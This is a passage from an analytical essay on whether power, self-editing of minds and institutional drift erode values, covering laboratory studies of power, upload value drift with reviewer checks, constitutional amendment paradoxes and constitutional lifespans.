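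The random choice of leaders rules out this last explanation for the experiments but leaves the other two open. Suppose that betraying your principles feels as bad to you as losing 100 points. You will turn down a selfish gain of 50 points and accept one of 150, though your values are the same in both cases. Extra followers create a similar problem, as Bendahan and colleagues acknowledged. A selfish choice that takes 60 points from the followers in total leaves a single follower with 130, but leaves each of three followers with 170. Someone who mainly dislikes seeing any one person do badly would find it easier to be selfish towards three people than towards one, without having become any less kind.

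Bendahan and colleagues preferred a different explanation, in which leaders feel discomfort when they break a social norm, but feel less of it as their power grows. If they are right, power changes how much a person cares about doing what others consider proper. But they inferred this decline from earlier research rather than measuring it, and a fixed discomfort, equivalent to losing 100 points, would also explain why leaders became more selfish when they got the fourth option.

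Of the leaders with little power, 53% also broke the rule they had endorsed, so many of the students were evidently ready to do so before they had much power. Greater power raised the figure to 81%. The extra power therefore explains why, at most, about another quarter of the leaders broke the rule.

Some other research also suggests that power brings out traits people already have. As Bendahan and colleagues recount, DeCelles and colleagues found in 2012 that people became more prone to selfishness with power if being moral was not an important part of how they saw themselves. Chen and colleagues had reported something similar in 2001 about people who see relationships as exchanges of favours. In the Swiss experiment, however, leaders who tested as honest were no better protected from the effect of power. This is weak evidence, because a sample of 168 leaders is small and may have missed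 such a difference.

Giurge and colleagues came closest to measuring a change in moral outlook. After learning how much power they would have, but before dividing the money, the leaders worked through three moral dilemmas, including whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. The researchers calculated what share of each leader's most important considerations were about justice and the common good. The share averaged 39%, and it was nearly 7 percentage points lower for leaders with three followers than for those with one.

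This result is striking because the dilemmas had nothing to do with the money. But leaders became noticeably more selfish only when they had more options, and their reasoning changed noticeably only when they had more followers. Giurge and colleagues found some signs of an indirect link between followers, reasoning and selfishness, which they called suggestive. They didn't test whether the change lasted, so the way a person thinks about euthanasia may change after she reads about her role in a money game, then change back when she goes home.

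Selection probably matters more in politics than in these games. MPR News' *Why power entices the wrong kind of people* (2022) introduces an interview with the political scientist Brian Klaas, who wrote *Corruptible*, a book about whether power spoils good people or attracts bad ones. Ajeya Cotra, in *Does power corrupt?*, finds it hard to tell. She thinks Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who lost his fortune, had much the same character before, during and after his time as a rich man, so she sees him as an example of how "the corrupt gain power".

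Selection and change can also work together. Bardi and colleagues measured the values of police trainees in England before training and again nine months later. Their results suggested that people who already hold the values their training promotes are the most likely to hold them more strongly afterward. Similarly, someone who goes into politics because she enjoys being in charge might come to enjoy it more.

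We would respond to each explanation differently. If power changes people, even a citizen picked by lot should hold office only briefly. If the wrong people seek power, picking citizens by lot might be enough. If power reveals character, we could try candidates out in minor posts first, though a minor post might not tempt them enough to reveal much. Premise 2 requires power to change people, but a ruler who was always cruel would be no safer than one who became cruel. The wider argument could therefore hold without this premise if the wrong people were likely enough to gain power.

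### An evolutionary account

In Yudkowsky's explanation, power both changes people's values and reveals tendencies they already had. Among our ancestors, he argues, a man who gained power and used it to take many wives and favour his own children would have left more descendants. But he would have won little support by announcing this plan, and people are not perfect liars. Evolution might therefore have favoured young men who sincerely believed that the old chiefs were corrupt and that the tribe needed someone better. Once in charge, they would find that they enjoyed power and felt justified in taking a larger share for themselves and their families. Because they had not planned this, an interviewer could not have caught them lying about it beforehand.

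If Yudkowsky is right, the revolutionary always had the capacity for corruption, but he has still lost the values he would have defended on reflection, which would count as value drift. Yudkowsky's theory would also explain why promises and honesty tests are so little use. He relies on the same theory in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* when he says that a Friendly AI would not share the human weakness for power.

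Yudkowsky admitted that the theory might sound like a just-so story, and that hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop any one man from rising too far above the others, so such an adaptation would have had less use. One reader complained that he had never established that such a tendency exists. Another argued that Hitler and Stalin don't fit the theory, because they seemed to use their power to gain more power and hurt their enemies, not to live in luxury. A third pointed out that power helps with almost any goal, so a mind could learn to like it without any special adaptation. If the third reader is right, a machine could come to want power too, though Yudkowsky might answer that wanting power for a good purpose isn't corruption.

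The testosterone result fits a biological explanation, but it also fits others. For example, people with more of the hormone may respond more strongly to rewards of any kind. The theory remains a reasonable guess about why power might corrupt people, but it assumes that power does.

Yudkowsky does not think the pull of unchecked power is irresistible. He once felt a surge of pleasure at the thought that he could publish a one-sided story about a reporter who had treated him unfairly. He recognised the feeling as that pull, and it passed after a few minutes. He also mentions George Washington, who is said to have refused a crown. But one reader asked whether anybody had seriously offered Washington a crown, and another doubted that a rich old man without children would have gained much from ruling a couple of million unruly backwoodsmen.

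### From three followers to the whole world

Some writers apply the psychology of power directly to national leaders. A 2026 article in LMU Magazine claims that people with power think less of others, cooperate less and tend to ignore or underestimate other people's pain. It says, "Power promotes unethical behavior." The evidence supports only the weaker claim that a modest amount of power made some students more selfish for about an hour.

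It's hard to know whether the effect would grow with more power. Nobody could punish or overrule the laboratory leaders, so in that respect they already resembled an all-powerful ruler. Even so, about a fifth of the leaders who had said at the start that the selfish option was wrong never chose it. But they had only a few rounds in which to give in, they had just heard from their classmates what a responsible leader should do, and the prize was less than $100.

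The games also measured only greed. A student can spend an extra 150 points, but a ruler who can already have anything she wants gains almost nothing by taking more. Greed might therefore matter less to such a ruler, while revenge, fear of rivals or belief in a cause might matter more. We can't learn much about those motives from a game about dividing money.

Some experiments suggest that power can improve people's behaviour. According to Giurge and colleagues, Handgraaf and colleagues found in 2008 that power made people more selfish, but that the effect weakened when the other person was completely powerless. Dubois and colleagues found in 2015 that power made people more willing to act unethically to benefit themselves, but less willing to do so to benefit others. People under an all-powerful ruler would be completely powerless, so Handgraaf's result is mildly reassuring. But how someone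 treats a helpless stranger in an experiment is weak evidence of how they would treat a helpless population over thirty years.

Dictators have held power closer to that of a world ruler, but they have usually fought their way to the top, so we can't infer from their lives what an average person would do with that power. Nobody measured their values beforehand, either. One of Yudkowsky's readers questioned the common assumption that Stalin began as an idealist and was ruined by power, asking whether the young Stalin would have objected to sending political opponents to the gulag for the sake of communism. If he would not have objected, then power gave him the means to act on his values without changing them.

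Researchers could get better evidence by surveying candidates' values before a close election and again some years later. Chance largely decides who wins a very close race, so if the winners' values changed much more than the losers', power would be the most likely reason. Hereditary monarchs might be informative too, because they did not have to seek power. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought kings often hand the work of ruling to their advisers without much regret, though he gave no figures. All of these rulers, however, would still have had parliaments, rivals or foreign enemies to worry about.

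As wedrifid put it, the claim that people don't keep their values when they gain power is too strong. Most adults' values change slowly, and no experiment has shown that power permanently replaces them. A more defensible premise is that power makes some people behave worse than they thought they should, and that we can't reliably identify them beforehand. That may still be enough for the argument about a single ruler whom nobody can remove, which needs only a high enough chance that power would corrupt the particular person who got it. Nobody has measured that chance for power on anything like that scale.

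## What might happen to a human mind that could rewrite itself

Wedrifid expected people's values to fare even worse if they could hack their own brains than if they merely gained power. Nobody can do this yet, so the prediction is untested. An enhanced person would still have a living brain with some improved parts, whereas an upload would be software, which is much easier to edit. For example, an upload could stop simulating the neurons it uses for multiplication and send the numbers straight to an ordinary processor. A genuine fusion of people and machines faces sizable technical challenges, according to *AI as IA* (2025), an overview of using AI to augment human thinking. For now, we have to reason from what we know about present brains and from what people say about imaginary edits.

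### How an edited mind could lose its values

Unlike an AI with a utility function, a person has no written goal to check a proposed change against. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of humans as badly designed AIs that have no idea what their final goals are and have passed safety tests only in a very narrow range of situations. A woman could write down her values before editing herself, but she would then interpret them with her edited mind. If she wrote "be kind" and then dulled her sense of other people's pain, she might still believe she was kind.

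A person who could rewrite her own mind might dull a feeling by accident. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so improving one part may upset the rest. His example was Williams syndrome, which is caused by a missing piece of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the normal fear of strangers. According to an account Yudkowsky took from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, the back of their brain is unusually small while the front is close to normal, so signals from the front, including some social emotions, have too much influence. If this is right, changing the size of one region can change how a person feels about strangers. One reader suggested that people with the syndrome talk so well because talking is the skill they can practise, but admitted that practice wouldn't explain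 the missing fear.

Another reader had noticed a smaller effect in everyday life from an antidepressant, which greatly improved their mood and energy but also led to a lot of pointless arguments. The reader thought a less introspective person would have missed the connection.

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, proposed that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is "a net evolutionary disadvantage". Otherwise, evolution would probably have made the change already. Several people objected that evolution favoured whoever left the most children when food was scarce, so an enhancement may have been a disadvantage only because it used too much energy. That is a good reason to think some enhancements would be worth having today, but it doesn't show that they would leave our values unchanged. Another reply was that brains often adapt after an injury, and could adapt to small improvements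 if we made them slowly. This doesn't show that our values would stay the same either, because a brain might recover all its abilities and still end up with different preferences.

A person could also edit her values away for comfort. Suppose she lies awake feeling guilty about how she treated a colleague, and she turns the guilt down for one night because it seems harmless and lets her sleep. Guilt was part of what would have stopped her from doing it again, so the next time she behaves worse, feels less bad about it, and has less reason to turn the guilt back up.

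Wei Dai has written about several such "human safety problems" on the AI Alignment Forum. Machine-learning systems often fail on data unlike the data they learned from, and he suspects that human values are similar. They may make sense only within a small range of situations and become almost random outside it. He imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. He asks whether she may switch it off, and whether it matters if she saves the game first or if identical creatures are living in another copy. Our instincts developed without such cases, but an upload might face them every day.

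One commenter took the opposite view, that instincts keep reasoning safe. If someone's theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, we should hope that he recoils from it. Wei Dai later suggested that feeling and reasoning act as checks on each other. If so, the woman who reduced her guilt had disabled one of her two checks.

Wei Dai also worries about deliberate manipulation. Anyone trying to change your values can easily test whether it worked, but you can't as easily tell manipulation from a useful argument. An AI safety researcher replied that people can often tell when they are on unfamiliar ground, and that deliberate reasoning has worked well far outside the environment it evolved in. Wei Dai agreed that people might reach the right answers given enough time and friendly discussion, though he expected many mistakes along the way. He thought an upload could even be safer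 than a living person if it stayed in a familiar virtual world, had other people for company, and was out of reach of manipulators.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, are as concerned about uploads as about AIs. They expect people with an IQ above 250 to be just as dangerous to the rest of us as an artificial superintelligence. They argue that an upload without a body would usually not get hungry, thirsty or tired, and so would not want the same things as a human. Once free of human weaknesses, it might lose all allegiance to humanity because it would no longer be human. That last step is true only by definition, since they count only unaltered humans as humanity. People often go on caring about a group after they leave it, as many who escape poverty care about the poor. But an upload that doesn't eat would have one less reason to prevent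 a famine, because it couldn't starve.

Finally, a changed mind will probably approve of the change. One of Yudkowsky's readers found this reassuring, because people's goals change all the time and people tend to be happy that their goals have improved, as judged by the new goals. But we would expect them to be equally happy if their goals had got worse, and another reader pointed out that a person who deleted her own intelligence wouldn't regret it either.

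### A hundred edits

Suppose an upload makes 100 edits to herself, and each has a 99% chance of preserving the values that matter. If the edits are independent, the chance that those values survive all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance drops below half at the 69th edit. To be 99% sure of keeping her values through all 100, she would have to reduce the risk from each edit to about one in 10,000.

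Nobody knows how risky each edit would be, and the risk would probably change from one edit to the next. Yudkowsky thought that each edit would take the brain further from the conditions in which its parts evolved to work together, so later edits would be more dangerous. But a more intelligent upload might be better at editing. He described human enhancement without help from a superintelligent AI as a race to get good at editing before the brain breaks down.

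The upload could keep backups, but a backup helps only if somebody decides to restore it, and she may be content with her altered values. She would do better to let outside reviewers examine her after each edit and reverse any that had damaged her values. If they caught nine in ten harmful edits, the risk from each edit would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and her values would survive 100 edits about 90% of the time.

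| Assumption | Chance that her values survive 100 edits |
|---|---|
| 1% risk from every edit | 37% |
| Risk rises steadily from 1% to 3% | 13% |
| Risk starts at 1% and halves with each edit | 98% |
| 1% risk, and reviewers reverse half of the harmful edits | 61% |
| 1% risk, and reviewers reverse nine in ten | 90% |
| 1% risk, and reviewers reverse 99 in 100 | 99% |

Two reviewers who each catch nine in ten harmful edits will together catch 99 in 100, but only if their mistakes are independent. Unedited copies of the upload would know her well, but they would probably share the same blind spots, so adding more of them might not help much.

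Reviewers could also approve a long series of changes that were each too small to notice. To avoid this, they could compare her with her original self. Suppose they do this only once, after the hundredth edit, and restore the original if they find that her values have changed. If they catch nine in ten such changes and raise no false alarms, she has a 37% chance of being improved with her values intact, a 57% chance of being restored to her original self, and a 6% chance of losing her values for good. The risk of permanent loss would be 10% if equally good reviewers checked her after every edit, so a single check is safer, but it would leave her without any improvement more often than not.

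A late check also requires every edit to stay reversible and the edited woman to accept the verdict. Yudkowsky warned that some kinds of madness might take a while to appear. He described going back to a backup as being "murdered or suspended to disk", though one reader thought that doing so soon after the edit would be more like wasting a day. After a decade, she would have new memories and friendships to lose, and she might well refuse to go back.

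### Would people make these edits?

She might never get that far if people are unwilling to change their own characters. *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies on whether healthy young people would take drugs to enhance their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they thought fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate. If they found an enhancement morally acceptable, they were more likely to want it legal, but not more willing to take it.

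Most people seem to consider moral traits more essential to identity than any other part of the mind. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) found this in five experiments, in which memory also mattered a fair amount and perception mattered least. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) explain that participants imagined that someone's traits had changed and judged how much the person would change as a result. They thought a change in empathy or criminality would make more difference than a change in shyness, memories or physical features.

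Some people would apparently refuse even an improvement. In Levine's summary of this research, *the self is moral*, people offered an imaginary pill to improve their moral character say they would decline, because taking it would mean abandoning themselves. *Moral Enhancement Can Kill* argues that they could be right, because under certain conditions moral enhancement ends the person's existence.

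This reluctance may not protect anyone for long. Riis and colleagues found that when an advertising tagline presented a drug as enabling the fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental ones. A woman could presumably talk herself into an edit in the same way, by deciding that the new trait had been part of her all along.

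People would also have to know that an edit threatened their values. Someone who would never alter her empathy may gladly improve her concentration, and the two may depend on some of the same mechanisms. She may feel she has little choice, too. *AI as IA* suggests that if superintelligent AI threatens to make people obsolete, they will have more reason to merge with machines.

We should be careful with evidence from imaginary cases. *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, a review of this research, mentions concerns about asking people whether a man would still be himself after his brain had moved to another body. Their answers may not tell us much about what they would do if they could edit their own minds.

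### Telling growth from drift

Refusing every change would be a mistake as well. A woman who fixed her values at 20 would keep every prejudice she had at that age and have no way of discovering that they were prejudices. Many of the changes people are most grateful for, including many that come with growing up, are ones they could not have judged properly beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches you something you could not have learned without it and also changes what you care about, as having a child often does. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word "aspiration" for the effort to acquire a value you don't yet fully have, as when someone bored by opera keeps going because she suspects there is something in it.

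The objection is even stronger for minds that surpass our own. If an upload understands suffering much better than we do and changes her values as a result, our disapproval may only reflect our poorer understanding. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* argues that the more future civilisations differ from present-day humans, the less we can judge whether they are good or bad. Its author doubts, for instance, that our idea of murder would apply to a digital mind that can copy itself without limit. He wants to keep the future human, but his point makes it harder to claim that an inhuman future would be a catastrophe. He also takes the point too far, since we would surely understand what was wrong with torturing such a mind if it felt pain as we do.

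So we need some way to tell growth from drift. The table tries four questions on three changes.

| Question | Religious conversion | Cured addiction | Brain injury that destroys empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the earlier self approve, after learning the facts and thinking carefully? | Depends on the facts, and perhaps on the order of the arguments | Yes, if she really wanted to quit | Almost certainly not |
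| Did the person choose the change, or reach it through experience and argument? | Sometimes, but not if a group isolated and pressured her | Usually | No |
| Would the person choose it again, having known both conditions? | Often, though some converts leave | Probably | Perhaps, because he no longer cares about others |
| Can the person still recognise a mistake and turn back? | Yes, if she remains free to doubt | Yes | Probably not |

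Conversion is the hardest case. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker discuss the reverse, in which people who learned in early childhood to serve God as a final goal later give it up. They call these people "God Friendly" before the change, which they describe as removing a bias. A believer would say these people had lost the most important thing in their lives. We can't settle this without deciding whether God exists, because the earlier self's informed opinion would depend on it. But a convert who thought freely and could still leave is less likely to have been led astray than one who couldn't.

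Growth doesn't always come from being persuaded by reasons. A drug that dulls a smoker's craving doesn't persuade her of anything, but if she took it because she wanted to quit, the result is what she hoped for. Editing a mind would often work like this, so a change doesn't count as drift just because it was mechanical.

The injured man shows why we can't rely on how people feel afterward. Suppose instead that his injury had removed a violent temper he had always hated. Although he didn't choose the change, his earlier self would be delighted, so it would be luck and not value drift. The first question is therefore decisive, and the other three help mainly because we can't normally ask the earlier self.

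If a person who edited her own mind were an upload, reviewers could wake a copy from before the edits, let it study her new life for a year, and ask what it thought of the changes. They would need to wake several copies and present the arguments to each in a different order, in case the order determined the answer. If the copies disagreed, there might be no fact about whether she had grown or drifted. If a transformative experience had changed her, a copy might need to have the same experience to understand the change, and by then it would no longer be the earlier self.

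### In what sense humans are not Friendly

Humans are not Friendly in the narrow sense, because nobody can guarantee that a person who repeatedly rewrote her own mind would keep what was good in her values.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, sets a still higher standard. He argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, and that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake. An upload would fail this standard, but by his account so would every superintelligent machine, so his argument gives us no reason to trust the machine more than the upload.

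The mechanisms described here would change values in many directions, so we can't conclude that most edited people would become cruel. A mind that lost some of its values might just be eccentric or withdrawn. But a few cruel minds with enormous power could do a great deal of harm. Yudkowsky thought in 2009 that malfunctioning AIs would mostly kill people, whereas human upgrading might produce insane gods who ruled over them forever, though he admitted he had not observed any of this.

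Yudkowsky has since become more favourable to enhancement. tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that amplifying human intelligence would probably reduce the risk of human extinction, partly because Yudkowsky now recommends it as a main way out if the world can delay superhuman AI for a while. Tsvibt acknowledges the problem of value drift. A commenter on *overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objected that nobody knows how to increase intelligence in humans or machines while keeping their preferences the same.

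The objection is weaker against a single modest enhancement. A child born with genes for high intelligence doesn't rewrite herself and has no earlier self whose values she could betray. The objection is much stronger against an upload who makes thousands of unsupervised edits to her own mind. Premise 2 is plausible for that upload. It is much less plausible for someone whose reviewers can reverse her edits, but a ruler with nobody above her could dismiss her reviewers.

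## Whether institutions have values they can keep

A ruler who can dismiss her reviewers may still have to deal with a constitution, courts and a civil service. According to premise 3 of the argument about human rulers, these would not help for long, because institutions keep their values no better than people do. To test this, we have to decide what it means for an institution to have values apart from those of the people in it.

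### Three judges and a builder

A customer sues a builder for breach of contract, and three judges hear the case. The builder is liable if and only if the two had a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), who had earlier named this the doctrinal paradox, point out that the result depends on how the court votes. If the judges vote on the outcome, the builder wins by two to one. If they vote on each issue and draw the conclusion from those votes, he loses, although only Judge C thinks he should. Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma,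 and it can affect any group that must answer several connected questions.

The philosophers List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can meet four requirements at once: working for whatever consistent views the judges hold, counting every judge equally, treating every question alike, and always giving a complete and consistent set of answers. The builder's case shows why. Since the rule counts every judge equally and treats every question alike, it can only count votes. If two votes are enough to accept a statement, the court accepts that there was a contract, that the builder broke it and that he isn't liable. If two votes aren't enough, one vote must be, because the court has to accept either a statement or its denial. The court then finds the builder liable on Judge C's vote, while holding on Judge B's vote that there was no contract.

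A court can avoid inconsistency by treating the questions differently, for example by voting only on the contract and the breach and deriving its verdict on liability from those votes. List and Pettit argue that groups that keep their judgements consistent in such ways can be agents in their own right. The court that finds the builder liable holds a position that most of its members reject.

Critics reply that such a position may result from one member voting strategically. Judge A wants the builder to win because she thinks he didn't break the contract. If the court votes issue by issue, she can get the result she wants by pretending to doubt that there was a contract. The court will then hold that there was no contract, though two of its three judges think there was one, and we can't explain this without looking at Judge A's motives. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes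 evidence that could help decide between the two views. When the US Supreme Court's stated premises differ from the reasons that most of its members support, later judges might give both equal weight, which would suggest that the Court has a mind of its own. If they gave more weight to the majority's reasons, we could explain the Court's decisions by its members' views.

The dilemma concerns judgements about a case, but whether a government has a utility function depends on its preferences between outcomes. An older puzzle about voting is more relevant. Suppose three ministers rank their priorities from highest to lowest. The first minister's order is schools, roads, tax cuts; the second's is roads, tax cuts, schools; and the third's is tax cuts, schools, roads. Two of the three prefer schools to roads, two prefer roads to tax cuts, and two prefer tax cuts to schools. No utility function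 fits these majority preferences, because they form a cycle. But ministers often agree, or have a leader who settles the matter, so the puzzle shows only that a government may lack a utility function even if every minister has one.

The example of the judges shows that an institution's decisions depend on its procedures as well as its people. If the court changed how it votes, the builder's case would come out differently even though no judge had changed her mind. Conversely, all the judges could retire and their successors could go on deciding such cases in the same way. For premise 3, it seems enough to say that an institution has a value if its rules and habits keep leading to the same kind of result when its members change. An institution can have values in this sense without having a mind, and it can lose them without any of its members becoming a worse person.

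### Rules for changing the rules

Institutions have one advantage over a woman who edits her own brain. They can write their values down, and many people can keep copies and argue about what the words mean. But most constitutions include a procedure for amending them, and politicians can use that procedure to change the procedure itself.

Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, explains why this is odd. Suppose that, under a constitution's amendment clause, an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it. Three-quarters of the states then ratify a new clause that requires all of them to agree. The Danish jurist Alf Ross analysed such a change as a deduction:

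- Rule: an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it.
- Fact: three-quarters of the states have ratified the new clause.
- Conclusion: the new clause is valid, so an amendment is valid if and only if every state ratifies it.

The conclusion contradicts the rule it came from. Ross argued that if the old clause expired the moment the new one took effect, the two laws would never conflict, but the new clause would still be deduced from a rule it contradicts. He concluded that a clause can't lawfully amend itself.

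Suber accepts the contradiction but rejects Ross's conclusion. He found that 47 of the 50 American states had used an amendment clause to amend itself, and that lawyers didn't find this controversial. In his view, a law is valid because officials and citizens treat it as valid, regardless of what logicians think. An AI that had to prove every change correct might get stuck on this contradiction, as it would on the Löbian obstacle. A legislature can pass an amendment without such a proof, which makes a constitution easier to repair but also easier to damage.

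While preparing for his US citizenship hearing in 1947, the logician Kurt Gödel told his friend Oskar Morgenstern that he had found contradictions in the Constitution and could show how somebody might legally become a dictator. Morgenstern and Albert Einstein, who were his witnesses, urged him not to mention it. At the hearing, the examiner asked what kind of government Austria had had. Gödel replied that it had been a republic, but that its constitution had allowed it to become a dictatorship. When the examiner said that this could not happen in America, Gödel answered, "Oh, yes, I can prove it," and the examiner hastily dropped the subject.

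Morgenstern (1971), in *Oskar Morgenstern's account of Kurt Gödel's naturalisation*, dictated this story 24 years after the event, without looking at his notes. Kegler (2009), who rediscovered the account in 2008, calls it the only first-hand account of the hearing. In a second-hand version from 1978, quoted in *Gödel and the Constitution of the United States*, Gödel announces his discovery the day before the interview, whereas Morgenstern remembered discussing it many months earlier. Gödel probably did have some such worry, but Morgenstern never says what the contradiction was, and Kegler wrote that everybody is still free to speculate. A natural guess is that a faction could use the amendment clause to make amendments easier, then use the easier procedure to abolish the rest of the constitution.

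The German constitution, the Basic Law, protects some principles from amendment. Under Article 79, an ordinary amendment needs two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, their participation in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

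But Article 79(3) doesn't list itself among the things that nobody may amend. Read literally, it would allow a large enough majority to repeal the clause and then abolish democracy. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* describes a rule as entrenching itself if it also forbids changes to its own wording, and this protection may be implied. A German court could reasonably find it implied here, because otherwise the clause would protect very little, but Germany would then be relying on its judges as much as on the text.

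Suber doubts that even a self-entrenching rule can last. He argues that law can tolerate paradox but not immutability, and that courts typically approve the change when people do alter such a rule. In Leviton's interview *made to be broken*, the constitutional scholar Albert gives the example of the constitution that John Locke wrote for Carolina in 1669. Locke meant it to be unamendable and permanent, but it did not last. Few people today would regret this, since the document was also meant to establish a feudal system and keep democracy out. *America's Amoral Constitution* describes the opposite approach, in which people can change any rule or principle if they follow the procedure. Neither approach guarantees good values, because a permanent clause preserves any mistakes in it and later generations can introduce new ones when they amend a clause.

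### How long constitutions last

We can measure how long constitutions survive, even if we can't measure how long a country keeps its values. For *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton tried to identify every constitution adopted by an independent state between 1789 and 2006, leaving out the United Kingdom. They counted a change as an amendment if politicians followed the existing amendment procedure, and otherwise as a replacement. The US Constitution therefore counts as a replacement, because its framers ignored the procedure in the Articles of Confederation.

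Elkins and colleagues found 792 constitutions. Later ones had replaced 518 of these, governments had formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. A simple average of completed lifespans would be misleading, because nobody knows how long the surviving constitutions will last. They therefore used an event-history model, which estimates the risk that a constitution will end at each age if it has lasted until then. A constitution adopted in 2000 and still in force in 2006 is used to estimate the risk only for the first six years.

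The average lifespan of a constitution was 17 years, and half had ended by the age of 18. About 7% lasted less than two years, and only about a fifth to a quarter lasted 50. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, puts the median lifespan at 19 years. Albert puts the average in democracies at 43 years, and The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have ever lasted 100 years.

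A country often keeps many of its values when it replaces its constitution, which makes these figures less alarming. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features. The correlation between a new constitution and the one it replaced was 0.53, compared with 0.98 between the versions before and after a year of amendments. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, and its government remained authoritarian under them. A country's values can also change while its constitution stays in force. Chile moved from dictatorship to democracy under the constitution that General Pinochet had commissioned, though with significant amendments.

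Constitutions that are easier to amend seem to last longer. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's amendment procedures, such as the size of the majority required, to estimate how easy it was to amend. With other influences held at their averages, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had an estimated 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. They think this is because a leader who finds the rules inconvenient will amend them if he can, and otherwise may throw them out. Norway's constitution had lasted 200 years by 2014, and Ginsburg and Melton attributed this mostly to how easy it is to change.

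We shouldn't rely too much on the exact percentages. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) reports that other scholars severely criticised the statistical method, and that Ginsburg and Melton later accepted that existing measures of amendment difficulty, including their own, had flaws. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All* (2014), they found that a country's "amendment culture", its shared attitudes to whether amendment is desirable, predicts constitutional change better than the formal rule does. In Britain, for instance, politicians' self-restraint discourages constitutional change even though there is no written amendment rule.

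An easily amended constitution may survive because people keep changing what is in it. This kind of survival doesn't help an institution keep its original goals, but it is closer to what Muehlhauser and Bostrom wanted from an AI, which was a stable procedure whose results can improve. The same procedure can also make things worse. For example, in the 15 years or so before 2007, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got their countries' constitutions amended so that they could run again.

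### How an institution loses its purpose

An institution can drift without anyone deciding to change its aims. The sociologist Robert Merton described how officials come to treat a rule as an end in itself rather than a means. A clerk who began checking forms to help applicants may end up turning people away because their forms are wrong.

Greek constitutional law includes a procedure that survives without serving its purpose. Parliament must consider a constitutional revision in two phases, with a general election in between. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* says the election was meant to give the people a larger role. In practice, Greeks vote for a party or a favourite candidate, and the proposed revision doesn't normally affect their choice. The election therefore slows revision without showing what voters think of the proposal. This is only part of what Merton had in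 mind, because Greek politicians follow the rule without getting its intended benefit but may not value the delay for its own sake.

The sociologist Robert Michels argued that even organisations founded on democratic principles come under the control of a few insiders, who know how the organisation works and want to stay in power. Roughly this happened under Brazil's 1934 constitution. It extended political rights to most Brazilians and strengthened the courts and the legislature, but it also barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938. In 1937 he declared it void and replaced it with one that gave him more power and let him stay in office longer. Elkins and colleagues think he succeeded partly because so few people were ready to defend a constitution that was only three years old.

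In the Brazilian case, we can't tell whether Vargas's values changed, for the same reasons that individual corruption is hard to identify. This hardly matters here, because the constitution failed to limit him, and it was supposed to limit presidents whatever their values.

### Corporations as unfriendly machines

Some people think that institutions are already the kind of agent that Yudkowsky feared. A large company can do things that no single person could, such as design and build an airliner, and it keeps pursuing profit after its founders have died. If its profits don't depend on the people downstream of its factory, it may poison their river without hating them, much as the AI in the Riemann hypothesis story destroyed humanity. On this view, states do the same in pursuit of power.

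The comparison is fair about motives, but it exaggerates what companies can do. A company that wanted to poison a town would need chemists, drivers and accountants, any of whom could refuse or call the police. Rivals could take its customers, and courts could fine it or close it down. It also can't redesign itself overnight. These restraints often fail, because employees obey bad orders and companies influence the politicians who write the laws. But none of them depends on the company having good values. A company that could replace most of its staff with obedient machines would no longer be restrained by the risk of employees refusing.

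The comparison also conflicts with premise 3. People who compare companies to unfriendly AIs complain that companies hold on to their goal too firmly, but according to premise 3, institutions lose their goals. Both could be true if institutions mostly lose the values that reduce their money or power. A newspaper founded to inform the public and make money can stop informing the public and still exist, but it can't lose money forever. If so, accidental edits to an upload might only make her eccentric, but an institution under pressure to survive is more likely to drift towards whatever brings it money or power.

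### Who chooses an AI's values

If institutions do tend to want money and power, it matters whether they build the first powerful AIs. Bill Hibbard, who later criticised CEV, argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003) that they would. He objected to a claim in *Creating Friendly AI* that the brightest researchers would lead the most advanced projects and be the most likely to handle the problems of Friendly AI. He thought that their employers would make the decisions. Researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations would hire them, buy their work or read it in journals, and governments might seize it, as they had seized research on cryptography in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers rather than a researcher's desktop. Corporations would train them to value profit, and governments would train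 them to value political and military power.

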